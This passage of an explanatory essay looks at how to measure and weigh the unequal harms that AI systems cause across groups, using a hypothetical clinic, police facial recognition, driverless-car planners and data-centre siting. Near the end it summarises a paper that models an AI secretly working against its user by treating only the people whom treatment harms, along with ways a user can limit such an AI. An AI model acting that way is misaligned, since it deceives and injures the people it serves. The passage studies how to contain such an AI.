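All three measures get worse under System X, so any of them would prompt a closer look. Under System Y, they move in different directions, even though Y helps both groups. Y prevents more cases per 1,000 in group B than in group A, so the difference narrows. But it prevents a larger proportion of the cases in group A, so the ratio and B's share both rise. An evaluator could truthfully report either that Y widened the disparity or that Y narrowed it.

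Ratios and differences also conflict in official health statistics. In *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities*, Harper, King and colleagues (2010) compared prostate cancer deaths among Black and white American men in 1990 and 2005. The death rate fell by 31% for Black men and 36% for white men. The Black-to-white ratio rose from 2.18 to 2.38, while the difference shrank from 42.3 to 31.3 deaths per 100,000. When harm is growing, the ratio can be the measure that improves. Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, obesity rose from 13.8% to 24.1% among less educated American men and from 8.6% to 17.1% among more educated men. The difference widened from 5.2 to 7 percentage points, but the ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.41.

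### Why rare harms have large ratios

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, gives the basic relationship:

ratio = 1 + difference / lower rate

A difference of 2 cases per 1,000 gives a ratio of 1.2 if the lower rate is 10 per 1,000, but 3 if the lower rate is 1 per 1,000. In practice, the difference usually shrinks as harm becomes rarer, but often more slowly than the lower rate, so the ratio still rises. Suppose risk scores follow the same bell curve in two groups, but one group's average is half a standard deviation higher. A threshold one standard deviation above the other group's average flags 31% of the higher-scoring group and 16% of the lower-scoring one, a ratio of 1.9. If the threshold rises to three standard deviations above that average, it flags 0.62% and 0.14%, a ratio of 4.6, although the groups' scores have not changed. This helps to explain why the ratio of false matches in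 the British police's facial recognition test rose steeply as the threshold went up.

Than nevertheless prefers ratios, because when a harm is rare, the difference between two groups' rates can be small even if one group suffers the harm several times as often. To keep the ratio from becoming huge when the lower rate is close to zero, Than sets a floor and divides the higher rate by the lower rate or the floor, whichever is larger. At the 0.80 threshold in the police test, a floor of 0.5% would reduce the ratio between Black and white people's false match rates from more than 130 to 11, and a floor of 1% would reduce it to 5.5. Setting the floor still requires someone to decide how rare a harm must be before the comparison stops mattering.

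A ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts people who suffer a harm or people who escape it. Without AI, 980 people per 1,000 in group B escape the harm and 990 in group A, so B's rate is 98.99% of A's. Under System Y the figures are 984 and 993, or 99.09%. The disparity under Y is therefore wider when measured by the ratio of harms but slightly narrower when measured by the ratio of non-harms. Even System X looks harmless by the ratio of non-harms, at 97.9%, far above the 80% warning threshold in the American "four-fifths rule" for hiring. The difference between the groups is the same size whether the evaluator counts harms or non-harms. Harper, Ruder and colleagues (2013), in *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses*, advise analysts who use relative measures to keep to one definition throughout.

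### The values behind the choice

Harper and colleagues (2010) argue that relying on the ratio alone implicitly treats equality as the only thing that matters. If prostate cancer death rates fell to 2.2 per 100,000 for Black men and 1.0 for white men, the ratio would still be slightly above its 1990 level, although almost nobody would be dying of the disease. They recommend also looking at the difference, because it allows for considerations other than equality.

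*On the Choice of Absolute or Relative Inequality Measures* (Asada 2010) disputes this account, arguing that someone who cares only about inequality could reasonably use either measure. That seems right. Rates of 10 and 20 per 1,000 have the same difference as rates of 110 and 120, so the difference, like the ratio, doesn't show how much harm there is. The 2013 paper, which shares its lead author with the 2010 one, nearly concedes the point. It says analysts should not choose an absolute measure merely because the amount of risk matters, since they can report that amount separately.

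Evaluators also have to choose whether to weight groups by size. Between about 1970 and 2000, inequality in life expectancy among American counties rose by 21% on a measure that counted every county equally, but fell by 10% on one that weighted counties by population. Counting groups equally suits an evaluator worried about small groups, but it gives chance fluctuations in a group of 500 as much influence as reliable results from 900,000 people.

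### Indexes for many groups

An evaluator with 26 groups would have 325 pairs to compare, so they may prefer a single index. The simplest is the worst-group rate, the highest harm rate in any group, which can be calculated from the group rates alone.

The concentration index also needs each group's size and an order from most to least disadvantaged:

C = (2 / μ) × Σ_j p_j h_j R_j − 1

Here p_j is group j's share of the population, h_j is its harm rate and μ is the overall rate. R_j is the share of the population that is more disadvantaged than the group, plus half the group's own share. If B is the more disadvantaged group at the clinic, R is 0.05 for B and 0.55 for A. Without AI, C is therefore (2 / 11) × (0.1 × 20 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 10 × 0.55) − 1 = −0.08. A negative value means that harm falls more heavily on the disadvantaged. Among American women, the index for smoking by education went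 from +0.07 in 1965 to −0.07 in 1983, as smoking moved from the better educated to the less educated. An index that ignores the order of the groups would miss that reversal. But many groups, such as ethnic groups, have no natural order. (Some versions of the index let the analyst set how much extra weight the disadvantaged receive.)

The Theil index, an entropy measure borrowed from the study of incomes, needs sizes and rates but no order:

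T = Σ_j p_j × (h_j / μ) × ln(h_j / μ)

The index is zero when every group has the same rate. An evaluator who has a continuous measure of each person's risk can also split the index into inequality between groups and inequality within them.

| | No AI | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group rate, per 1,000 | 20 | 26 | 16 |
| Concentration index | −0.08 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Theil index | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

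All three indexes worsen under X, but only because the group X harms was already the worst off. Suppose another clinic serves three income groups and introduces an AI system with these results.

| | People | Cases per 1,000 before | Cases per 1,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 100,000 | 20 | 12 |
| Middle income | 300,000 | 12 | 13 |
| High income | 600,000 | 10 | 9 |

Total cases fall from 11,600 to 10,500, but the middle group has 300 more cases, so this is a risk shift. Yet five summary statistics improve. The worst-group rate falls from 20 to 13, the concentration index moves from −0.10 to −0.08, the Theil index drops from 0.028 to 0.015, and the ratio and difference between the highest and lowest rates both shrink.

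An inequality index can improve because a group is harmed. Harper and colleagues imagine four equally large groups in which 50%, 40%, 30% and 10% of people smoke. The third group's rate then rises to 40% and nothing else changes. The groups' average distance from the overall rate stays at 12.5 points, but the overall rate rises from 32.5% to 35%, so an index that divides the first number by the second falls by 7%. An index that measures the average distance from the healthiest group rises by 11%.

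### AI Harmonics

These indexes all require harm rates, which incident databases can't provide. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, propose an index that needs only a ranking of severity. They used 816 expert annotations of incidents in AIAAIC, a public repository of AI controversies, which record the kind of harm and which of nine groups of people or organisations it affected. They ranked the nine groups from least to most severe and, for each kind of harm, plotted the ranks against the cumulative share of incidents. The index is the area under the resulting curve, which works out as

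AIH = (average rank − 0.5) / 9

Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harms at 0.73. Autonomy (0.53) and financial harms (0.51) scored lowest. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms are the most concentrated and need urgent attention.

The scores depend on a ranking of who was harmed, not how badly, so the index measures how highly ranked the typical victim is. The ranking, which is described as illustrative, puts artists lowest at 1, vulnerable groups at 7, government at 8 and the general public at 9. A harm that fell only on vulnerable people would therefore score 0.72, well below political and economic harms. A harm that fell only on artists would score 0.06, even though it would be just as concentrated.

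The order of the harms barely changed when the researchers swapped up to five pairs of neighbouring ranks or deleted most of the annotations. But if the groups could go in any order, the score for political and economic harms could range from 0.13 to 0.86. The method might help a regulator that has already agreed on a ranking decide which kinds of harm to examine first. It can't detect a risk shift, because it includes neither the number of people exposed nor a baseline. The plain counts may be more useful to an evaluator choosing which groups to watch. Users and vulnerable groups appeared most often, especially in incidents involving human rights.

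### Closing a gap by harming the better-off

Suppose the clinic adopts System Y and then misses more illnesses in group A, so A's rate rises from 7 to 16 per 1,000. The ratio is now 1, and the difference, the concentration index and the Theil index are all zero. Group B is no better off, and 8,100 more people in group A suffer the harm. Philosophers call this levelling down. They use it as an objection to strict egalitarianism, the view that only equality matters, because a strict egalitarian would have to call the change an improvement.

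Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common methods for making AI fair narrow gaps between groups partly by making results worse for the better-off group. These methods typically look for the most accurate model that treats groups equally on some measure, such as the share of cancers found. They lose the least accuracy by changing the predictions the model is least sure of, in both directions. If a lung cancer system missed a larger share of cancers in Black patients than in white patients, these methods would have it flag more Black patients as high risk, but also reclassify some white patients as low risk to close the rest of the gap.

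In runs of published examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, results improved for the worse-served group and declined for the better-served one. Those runs alone don't prove that the losses were avoidable. Developers usually report only the gap between groups, so readers can't tell who lost or by how much.

Imposing a fairness constraint on a model doesn't reliably narrow the gaps between groups. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a Fairlearn method on data from fields such as lending, criminal justice and health. The method narrowed nine of 14 large gaps but widened three of the four that were already very small. Adappanavar and colleagues also warn that clinical language models often give every patient the safest answer, such as a referral to a doctor, which improves their fairness scores without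 helping anyone.

Most egalitarians reply that they are pluralists who value welfare as well as equality, so they can say that levelling down makes things better in one respect but worse overall. Critics doubt that it makes things better even in one respect, because they think an outcome can't be better in any respect if it is better for nobody. Egalitarians who value equality for its own sake answer that inequality is bad even when it has no bad effects.

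Levelling down can also lead to later benefits. Officials in Benton County, Oregon, once suspended all marriage licences while the state's exclusion of same-sex couples was in dispute, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support for their cause. A university might have to cut money for prestigious men's sports to fund women's teams fairly. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such cases but argue that they rarely resemble medical AI, since missing one patient's cancer does not help find another's. However, if the clinic moved some of its limited check-ups from group A to group B, A's loss would make B's gain possible, and the levelling-down objection would not apply.

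The pluralist reply is a good defence of caring about equality, but it does not support judging a system only by the gap between groups. A pluralist also needs to know how much harm each group suffers.

### What to report together

Reporting guidelines for observational studies recommend giving both absolute and relative measures, but many studies of health inequality give only relative ones, according to *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*. Kjellsson, Gerdtham and Petrie, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements*, warn that it is easy to present whichever measure best supports a conclusion. Evaluators should therefore choose their measures before seeing the results.

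For the clinic, a sensible report would give total harm, each group's size and its harm rate with and without the AI, the change in each rate with its confidence interval, and the ratio and difference between the two groups' rates. B's share, the concentration index and the Theil index would add little, because with two groups of fixed size they all follow from the ratio. An index is more useful with dozens of groups, as long as the report also gives each group's rate.

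No other part of that report can replace the changes from the baseline. If a rival system lowered group A's rate to 3 per 1,000 and group B's to 15.6, its ratio would be 5.2, the same as System X's. B's share of the harm and both indexes would also be the same. But the rival would prevent 440 cases in group B, while System X would add 600.

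## Counting harm to worse-off people more heavily

Even with every group's change from the baseline in front of it, the clinic still has to decide whether 4,500 fewer cases in group A justify 600 more in group B. An equity weight makes that judgement explicit. If one case in group B counts as much as w cases in group A, the weighted totals are

No AI: 9,000 + 2,000w

System X: 4,500 + 2,600w

System Y: 6,300 + 1,600w

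With w = 1, the totals are unweighted and X is best. Y is better than X when 6,300 + 1,600w < 4,500 + 2,600w, which means w > 1.8. X is worse than no AI when 4,500 + 2,600w > 9,000 + 2,000w, which means w > 7.5. Y is better than no AI at any weight because it reduces cases in both groups.

People who disagree about the right weight can use these break-even values to check whether they would still rank the options the same way. For example, someone who sets w at 2 and someone who sets it at 7 would both prefer Y to X and X to no AI.

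### Where the weights come from

Economists often derive weights from income, because an extra £1,000 does more for a poor household than for a rich one. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which British officials use to compare the costs and benefits of government proposals, gives this formula:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

Both incomes are adjusted for household size and make-up. The exponent is an elasticity, meaning that when income rises by 1%, the value of an extra pound falls by about 1.3%. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of 2.5, and a group with twice the median gets 0.4. If the clinic used this formula, w would be group B's weight divided by group A's. W would exceed 1.8 if B's median income were below 64% of A's, and 7.5 if it were below 21%.

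Weights can also express a moral view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, regardless of how much extra money improves their lives. This justification is easy to confuse with the one that money loses value as people get richer. Layard and Oparina (2026) point out in *What is the public's social welfare function?* that someone who weights incomes only for the latter reason is still just adding up wellbeing.

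Layard and Oparina tried to measure the moral view directly. In August 2025 they asked 2,068 British adults how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on where the person starts. They fixed the value of a move from 2 to 3 at 100. The median answer was 80 for a move from 4 to 5, 60 from 7 to 8 and 49 from 9 to 10. The typical respondent therefore gave a move from 2 to 3 about twice the weight of a move from 9 to 10. For the clinic, a weight of 2 would be just enough to favour Y over X, but far too low to favour no AI over X.

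Many respondents struggled with the task. A fifth said the question made no sense to them, and their answers showed no aversion to inequality. Among those who found it clear, aversion was higher than in the sample as a whole, so the headline figure may be too low.

The method of asking matters even more. Layard and Oparina compare their results with those of Cooper and colleagues, who offered 300 British adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If a rise from 2 to 4 is worth 100, a rise from 8 to 10 was worth between 2 and about 12 in the gambles, depending on how the researchers combined the answers, and more than 50 when people were asked directly. The gambles imply weights of roughly 8 to 50, which would be enough to reject System X outright if group B's members were near the bottom of the scale and group A's near the top. In studies of income, too, people asked to approve or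 reject a transfer from rich to poor show much less aversion to inequality than people asked to choose between whole societies.

### Official rules

British officials who use income weights must show the weighted results beside the unweighted ones, and the Treasury suggests testing how uncertainty about a group's income affects the results. The exponent used to calculate the weights, an elasticity, is also uncertain. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 for this elasticity when officials compare present and future benefits, and lists estimates from 1.0 to 1.5. For a group on half the median income, that range gives weights from 2.0 to 2.8.

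Guidance from MHCLG, the British housing ministry, says that weights will be most relevant to policies that help people on low incomes relatively more. An agency that used weights only to support such policies would never apply them to a system like X, which shifts risk onto a poor group and would be rated worse with weights.

The United States briefly had a similar rule. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its instructions to federal agencies on analysing regulations. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025), the new version allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income, with an elasticity of 1.4. Agencies still had to publish the ordinary estimates, and could decide when to analyse the distribution of costs and benefits. They could treat the weighted estimate as the main one unless it was less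 informative about people's welfare than the ordinary one.

Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, examined modelling and data problems that such weights raise. By then, the budget office had rescinded the 2023 circular, on 12 February 2025, and reinstated the previous one, from 2003. A White House list of the office's memoranda shows no further change to the circular up to late June 2026.

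### One harm rate that stands for the whole distribution

A single weight on group B works for two groups, but an evaluator with dozens of groups would need a weight for each. The equally distributed equivalent (EDE) avoids this by deriving the weights from the harm rates. It is the uniform harm rate that would be as bad as the actual, unequal distribution. Sheriff and Maguire (2020), in *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice*, define "as bad" by imagining a person who will receive the risk of someone chosen at random from the population. If that person dislikes the chance of being among the worst off, the EDE is higher than the mean.

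To count harm to worse-off people more heavily, researchers first borrowed the Atkinson index from the study of incomes, but it gives misleading results for harms. It gives the most weight to people with the lowest values, who are the poorest when the values are incomes but the safest when they are risks. At an aversion of 0.5, it would give System X an equivalent of 6.4 cases per 1,000, below the mean of 7.1, as if the unequal spread were an improvement.

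Sheriff and Maguire correct this by reversing the sign of the aversion parameter. At the same strength, the corrected Atkinson formula gives 8.2 for X and 8.1 for Y, so Y is narrowly better. If the clinic instead counts people who escape the illness, the original formula is the right one, because the outcome being counted is good. It gives equivalents of 992.9 per 1,000 for X and 992.1 for Y, so X is better. Like a ratio of non-harms, this count makes the differences between people look tiny. *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis* (Maguire and Sheriff, 2011) likens this to a society of billionaires whose fortunes differ by a few dollars.

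The Kolm-Pollak form does not have this problem. For harms, it is

EDE = (1/a) × ln[Σ_j p_j × e^(a × h_j)]

where p_j is group j's share of the population, h_j is its harm rate and a is the aversion to inequality. An equivalent of 10.4 people harmed per 1,000 is the same as 989.6 unharmed, so the ranking of systems does not depend on which of them the evaluator counts. Adding 5 cases per 1,000 to every group also adds exactly 5 to the EDE. The Atkinson index, by contrast, depends only on proportions, so it treats death risks of 0.02% and 0.1% as no less unequal than risks of 20% and 100%.

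With an aversion of 0.1 per unit of harm per 1,000, the calculation for System X is 10 × ln(0.9 × e^0.5 + 0.1 × e^2.6) = 10 × ln(2.83) = 10.4.

| Cases per 1,000 | No AI | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.0 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Kolm-Pollak EDE | 11.6 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Added for inequality | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

One more case in group B raises the EDE by e^(a × gap) times as much as one more case in group A. This multiplier is the equity weight, and it grows with the gap between the groups. At this level of aversion, the weight is 2.7 without AI, 2.5 under Y and 8.2 under X.

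The aversion parameter a depends on the unit of measurement. If the clinic switched to cases per 100 people, it would have to raise a from 0.1 to 1. Otherwise the EDEs would drop almost to the means and X would appear better than Y.

Sheriff and Maguire tried the method on a proposed American limit on cancer-causing formaldehyde fumes from pressed wood. The rule would have cut the EDE by 0.073 fatal cancers per million for people below the poverty line and 0.055 for people above it, although richer people might have been expected to gain most because new homes and furniture have the highest levels. The conclusions stayed largely the same at lower and higher levels of aversion.

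### Weighting by income or by risk

Income weights give more weight to harm to poorer people, while the EDE gives more weight to harm to people at higher risk. If group B were richer than group A, its extra cases under System X would count for less with income weights but still count for more with the EDE. The EDE depends only on the risk being measured, so a poor person and a rich person at the same risk receive the same weight. Neither method accounts for someone's ability to contest or recover from a harm, except to the extent that income reflects it.

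The case for income weights is also weaker for illness than for money. If an analyst values an illness at what the patient would pay to avoid it, poor people's illnesses get low values, and an income weight can correct for that. But if every case already has the same value, the fact that an extra dollar matters less to richer people is no reason to multiply group B's cases by 2.5. To justify that weight, the clinic would need the moral argument for favouring the worse off.

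In principle, one measure could cover both. Sheriff and Maguire describe a proposal by the economist Marc Fleurbaey to calculate the lowest income each person would accept in place of their actual income if they could also have perfect health. A poor person in bad health would have a very low figure. Sheriff and Maguire call the data requirements daunting and knew of no one who had applied the measure in enough detail to judge an environmental rule.

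### Route planning for driverless cars

Engineers can also design the system itself to account for how risk is distributed. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote software that generates many possible paths for a driverless car and estimates the risk each path poses to every road user. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected injury, on a scale from 0 to 1. The injury estimate uses speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. They deliberately excluded age and sex.

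The planner excludes paths above a maximum acceptable risk if it has an alternative. It scores the rest for comfort, progress and risk, and picks the path with the lowest total. The risk score is a weighted sum of

- the average risk to all road users;
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users;
- the worst injury that could happen, however unlikely;
- a deduction for risk to people who are themselves responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules.

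The second term can reward levelling down. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 1 and a cyclist a risk of 6, while another gives both a risk of 6. The averages are 3.5 and 6, and the differences are 5 and 0. With equal weights, the two terms add up to 8.5 for the first path and 6 for the second. If the paths were otherwise alike, the planner would choose the second, which puts the passenger at greater risk without helping the cyclist. A planner that minimised the Kolm-Pollak EDE could never do this, because any increase in anyone's risk raises the EDE.

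Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with a "selfish" version that minimised only the risk to the car and a standard version that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each category, the ethical planner left the car about as safe as the selfish one did, while pedestrians and cyclists faced much lower risks. They still faced more risk than the car, because a collision injures them more. In the few crashes that occurred, total harm to everyone outside the car was similar with both planners.

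The researchers did not test a planner that minimised only average risk, which would also protect cyclists better than a selfish one. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the terms for equality and the worst injury made any difference. The simulated road users could not react to the car, so the test also left out the deduction for responsibility.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to public agreement, but also suggest that individual users might want to choose their own. Letting users choose would be a poor way to protect cyclists because, as they note, passengers have an incentive to prefer cars that protect them regardless of the harm to others.

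Later planners have kept the general approach. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) trains a driving system by trial and error using the first three terms, and treats all road users equally. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that planners usually define risk as harm to the automated car, and proposes a planner that can switch to minimising risk from any other road user's point of view.

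### Where to run the computers

AI also causes pollution through the electricity and water that data centres use, and operators can choose which data centre handles a request. In *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI via Geographical Load Balancing*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) simulated ten data centres in the United States, Europe and Asia that served a language model for 18 days. Their method minimises the energy bill plus a penalty on the largest carbon footprint and the largest water footprint at any site. This protects the worst-affected place. The researchers reject making all places equal because that could raise pollution at the cleaner sites.

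| How requests are placed | Energy cost per site | Carbon per site, tonnes | Carbon at the worst site, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest data centre | $47,038 | 111.8 | 143.5 |
| Lowest energy cost | $29,170 | 118.2 | 205.1 |
| Lowest total carbon | $47,708 | 90.5 | 166.8 |
| Equity-aware method | $37,643 | 105.7 | 139.4 |

Choosing data centres to minimise total carbon emissions cut the total by 19% compared with using the nearest data centre, but the worst site's footprint was 16% higher. No site emitted more than 143.5 tonnes when the nearest data centre was used, so at least one site's emissions must have risen. If a site's carbon footprint is a fair guide to local harm, this is a risk shift.

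The equity-aware method cut total carbon emissions by 5% and the worst site's emissions by 3%. With perfect knowledge of future demand, it could have cut them by 8% and 10%. It cost 29% more than the cheapest option but 20% less than using the nearest data centre. It emitted 17% more carbon in total than the lowest-carbon option, partly because it was also saving on energy.

Carbon is an imperfect guide to local harm, as in the dispute over California's emissions trading. Li and colleagues argue that electricity sources with high carbon emissions also tend to pollute the local air, but the power station may be far from the data centre. Their formula could give more weight to a drought-stricken region, but the simulation used plain carbon and water footprints, so it did not account for how many people lived nearby or how vulnerable they were. Protecting only the worst site also lets any other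 site's footprint grow, as long as it stays below the maximum.

In *Health-Informed Computing*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure harm more directly by estimating the health costs of air pollution from American data centres. They project that these costs will exceed $20 billion a year by 2028, and that the burden per household in the worst-affected counties will be up to about seven times the national average. They propose moving computing work between places and times to reduce the costs. This would take account of people's exposure, but it could lower the national total and still leave some counties worse off. In *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI*, Hajiesmaili, Ren and colleagues (2024) argue that operators should make fairness between regions a priority in its own right.

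### Testing a range of weights

Critics can fairly call equity weights arbitrary, because estimates of them vary widely. But an unweighted total also rests on a judgement that a case in group B counts as much as a case in group A. The 2023 American circular acknowledged this by calling ordinary estimates "traditionally weighted".

A more serious problem is that a weighted total can hide harm to the people it is meant to protect. With a weight of 3 on group B, System X lowers the clinic's weighted total from 15,000 to 12,300 and the Kolm-Pollak EDE from 11.6 to 10.4. Someone who saw only those figures would conclude that X was an improvement even after allowing for fairness, and would not learn that group B had 600 more cases. As with inequality indexes, reports should show the group rates alongside any weighted figure.

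Showing the result for a range of weights avoids relying on a single arbitrary one. For uncertain assumptions in general, the Treasury similarly requires officials to calculate switching values, the points at which a proposal would stop being worthwhile. For the clinic, the EDEs per 1,000 are as follows.

| Aversion | No AI | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| 0.02 | 11.1 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
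| 0.05 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| 0.10 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.15 | 12.0 | 12.8 | 8.7 |
| 0.20 | 12.5 | 15.1 | 9.0 |

Y overtakes X at an aversion of about 0.04, and X becomes worse than no AI at about 0.13. To see which part of the table is realistic, Sheriff and Maguire convert the elasticities used in other studies into values of a. For the clinic's figures without AI, the conversion is

a = elasticity × (mean harm rate / mean squared harm rate) = elasticity × 11 / 130

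The elasticities of 0.25 to 0.75 that the US Census Bureau often uses for incomes convert to aversions of 0.02 to 0.06. X is better than no AI across that range, but Y becomes better than X partway through it, so the range does not settle which of the two is better. The one study of an environmental benefit that Sheriff and Maguire knew of found a mean elasticity of 0.72 and a median of 2.8. The mean converts to an aversion of 0.06, at which X is still better than no AI, but the median converts to 0.24, at which X is much worse than no AI.

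Rankings in other fields also depend on the chosen level of inequality aversion. *Hundreds of grocery outlets needed across the United States* (2024), which applies the Kolm-Pollak EDE to the distance people live from a supermarket, cites a comparison of ten American cities in which the ranking changed with the level of aversion. *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024) uses the measure to choose where to build facilities, so the level of aversion can affect who lives near one.

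Uncertainty about the harm also makes the break-even weights uncertain. If the clinic's trial showed only that System X adds between 4.1 and 7.9 cases per 1,000 in group B, the weight at which X becomes worse than no AI could be anywhere from 5.7 to 11. With the other figures unchanged, the weight at which Y overtakes X could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.2. A clinic using a weight of 2 would then need better data on group B to choose between X and Y on this basis.

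## Looking for a system that keeps the gain without the shift

Equity weights can rank only the systems included in the comparison. System Y prevents 3,100 of the 3,900 cases that System X prevents and makes neither group worse off. A clinic should therefore look for systems like Y before considering whether X's harm to group B is worth accepting.

### Comparing total harm with the worst change

The evaluator can plot each option with total harm on one axis and the worst change in any group's harm rate on the other. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The frontier is the set of options that no other option dominates. Suppose the clinic also considers a third system.

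| | Total cases | Worst change in any group, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 11,000 | 0 |
| System X | 7,100 | +6 |
| System Y | 7,900 | −3 |
| Third system | 8,300 | +2 |

Y dominates both the third system and no AI, so the choice is between X and Y. Choosing Y protects group B but results in 800 more cases in total than choosing X.

Mixing the two systems seems to reduce the number of extra cases needed to protect group B on average, but it would still shift harm onto some of the group's patients. If the clinic used X in 40% of its branches and Y in the rest, group B's average rate would stay at 20 per 1,000 and the total would be 7,580 cases, only 480 more than with X alone. Group B's patients at the X branches would still have a rate of 26, and the evaluator would have to count them as a separate group to see the shift.

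### Training on the worst-off group

Average-loss training gives group B only a tenth of the weight. Worst-group training instead looks for the settings θ that make the largest group loss as small as possible:

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

Engineers usually do this by adjusting the groups' weights during training. After each round, they multiply group g's weight by e^(s × L_g), where s is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. The next round gives more weight to the groups with the largest losses.

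Worst-group training can raise the average loss substantially. In the earlier example of a single call-back value for both groups, it would set the value at the midpoint between the groups' best values, and the average loss would be almost three times as high as with average-loss training. Doctors were already using the midpoint, so protecting group B would give up the entire gain.

Worst-group training also does not compare each group's rate with its baseline. A system that left group A at 15 cases per 1,000 and group B at 15.5 would have a lower worst-group rate than Y. But group A's rate would have risen by 5 per 1,000, and total cases would have increased to 15,050. To prevent a risk shift, engineers can minimise total loss while keeping each group's loss at or below its baseline.

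The protection may not carry over to new patients. A large neural network can fit its training records almost perfectly, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves the method with nothing to correct. Group B's errors then appear only on patients outside the training records. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues showed this in 2020. When they stopped training early or penalised complex models, worst-group training raised accuracy in the worst-served group by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

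### Separate thresholds and models

Another option is to use a different threshold for each group. In the British police's facial recognition test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 only for Asian and Black people would have cut false matches from 4.0% to 0.2% for Asian people and from 5.5% to 0.6% for Black people. But misses would have risen from 0.6% to 0.8% for Asian people and from 0.8% to 3.2% for Black people. The police would also have had to classify the ethnicity of an unknown suspect, and a mistake could have led them to use the wrong threshold.

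The law sometimes forbids this approach. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Separate models avoid compromises between the groups but have less data to learn from. In the call-back example, suppose patients' own best values vary around their group's best value with a standard deviation of σ, and the two groups' best values are d apart. If group B supplies n records, a tenth of the total, a separate value serves B better than a pooled one when

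n > 1.1 × σ² / d²

If σ is five times d, about 28 records from group B are enough for a single number. A model with thousands of settings would need far more.

### Using the system only where it helps

The clinic could use System X for group A and leave group B's care to its doctors, which would result in 4,500 + 2,000 = 6,500 cases. Using X for group A and Y for group B would reduce the total to 6,100. Compared with using X for everyone, both options result in fewer cases in group B and the same number in group A. Avoiding the shift would therefore mean 800 more cases only if one system had to serve both groups.

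These totals are correct only if group A's gain does not depend on group B's loss. In the earlier replay of past cases, X cut the share of group B that received check-ups from 40% to 16%, which freed 24,000 check-ups. Returning them to group B would prevent 600 cases there. If those check-ups had been preventing 1,000 cases in group A, returning them would raise the total by 400 cases, to 7,500. The clinic could avoid this increase by paying for 24,000 more check-ups.

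The clinic also has to know which group needs protection. In a trial with 920 members of group B per arm, X has about a one in five chance of appearing to help them, even though it adds 6 cases per 1,000. If that happened, a clinic that used X wherever the measured effect was favourable would use it for group B.

Fixing the number of check-ups for each group would stop an AI from moving them between groups. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) examines this kind of limit for an AI that may secretly work against its user. In the paper's model, a successful treatment is worth 1, a harmful one −1 and no treatment 0. The user knows what share of each group would benefit and decides how many people to treat, but the AI chooses which people.

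Suppose four-ninths of a group would benefit from treatment and the user lets the AI treat that many people. With perfect information, a well-behaved AI would produce a gain of 4/9 per person in the group, while a hostile one would treat only people whom the treatment harms and produce a loss of 4/9. Treating fewer people reduces the possible gain and the possible loss equally, so limiting the number treated reduces exposure to the AI without improving the trade-off.

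Restricting the AI's information works better. If the user prevents the AI from identifying anyone with less than a one-third chance of benefiting, and lets it treat a sixth of the group, the best result is a gain of 1/6 and the worst is a loss of 1/18.

Fudenberg and Liang also find that a cautious user should rely on the AI for some groups and follow a fixed rule for the others, treating either everyone in the group or no one. In their example, treatment helps 44% of people aged 18 to 39, 70% of those aged 40 to 75 and 10% of those over 75. As the user becomes more cautious, they should stop relying on the AI for the oldest group first and the youngest last, because reliance is safest where the chance that treatment helps is closest to 50%.

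This supports selective use, but it isn't a reason for the clinic to protect its most vulnerable patients, because the model adds up results across groups. The model's worst case is also much harsher than the ordinary errors behind most risk shifts. And the model has no shared pool of treatments, so it leaves out the main benefit of a quota at the clinic, which is to keep group B's check-ups from going to group A. Even with a quota, X could still choose the wrong patients within group B.

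### Knowing when to stop searching

Training a model involves chance, such as the random order of the training records, so repeating it can produce models that are equally accurate overall but differ in how they affect each group. A company can train several models and keep the one with the smallest gap between groups, but critics object that such a search could go on forever.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose stopping when

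b × (expected reduction in the gap from one more model) ≤ c

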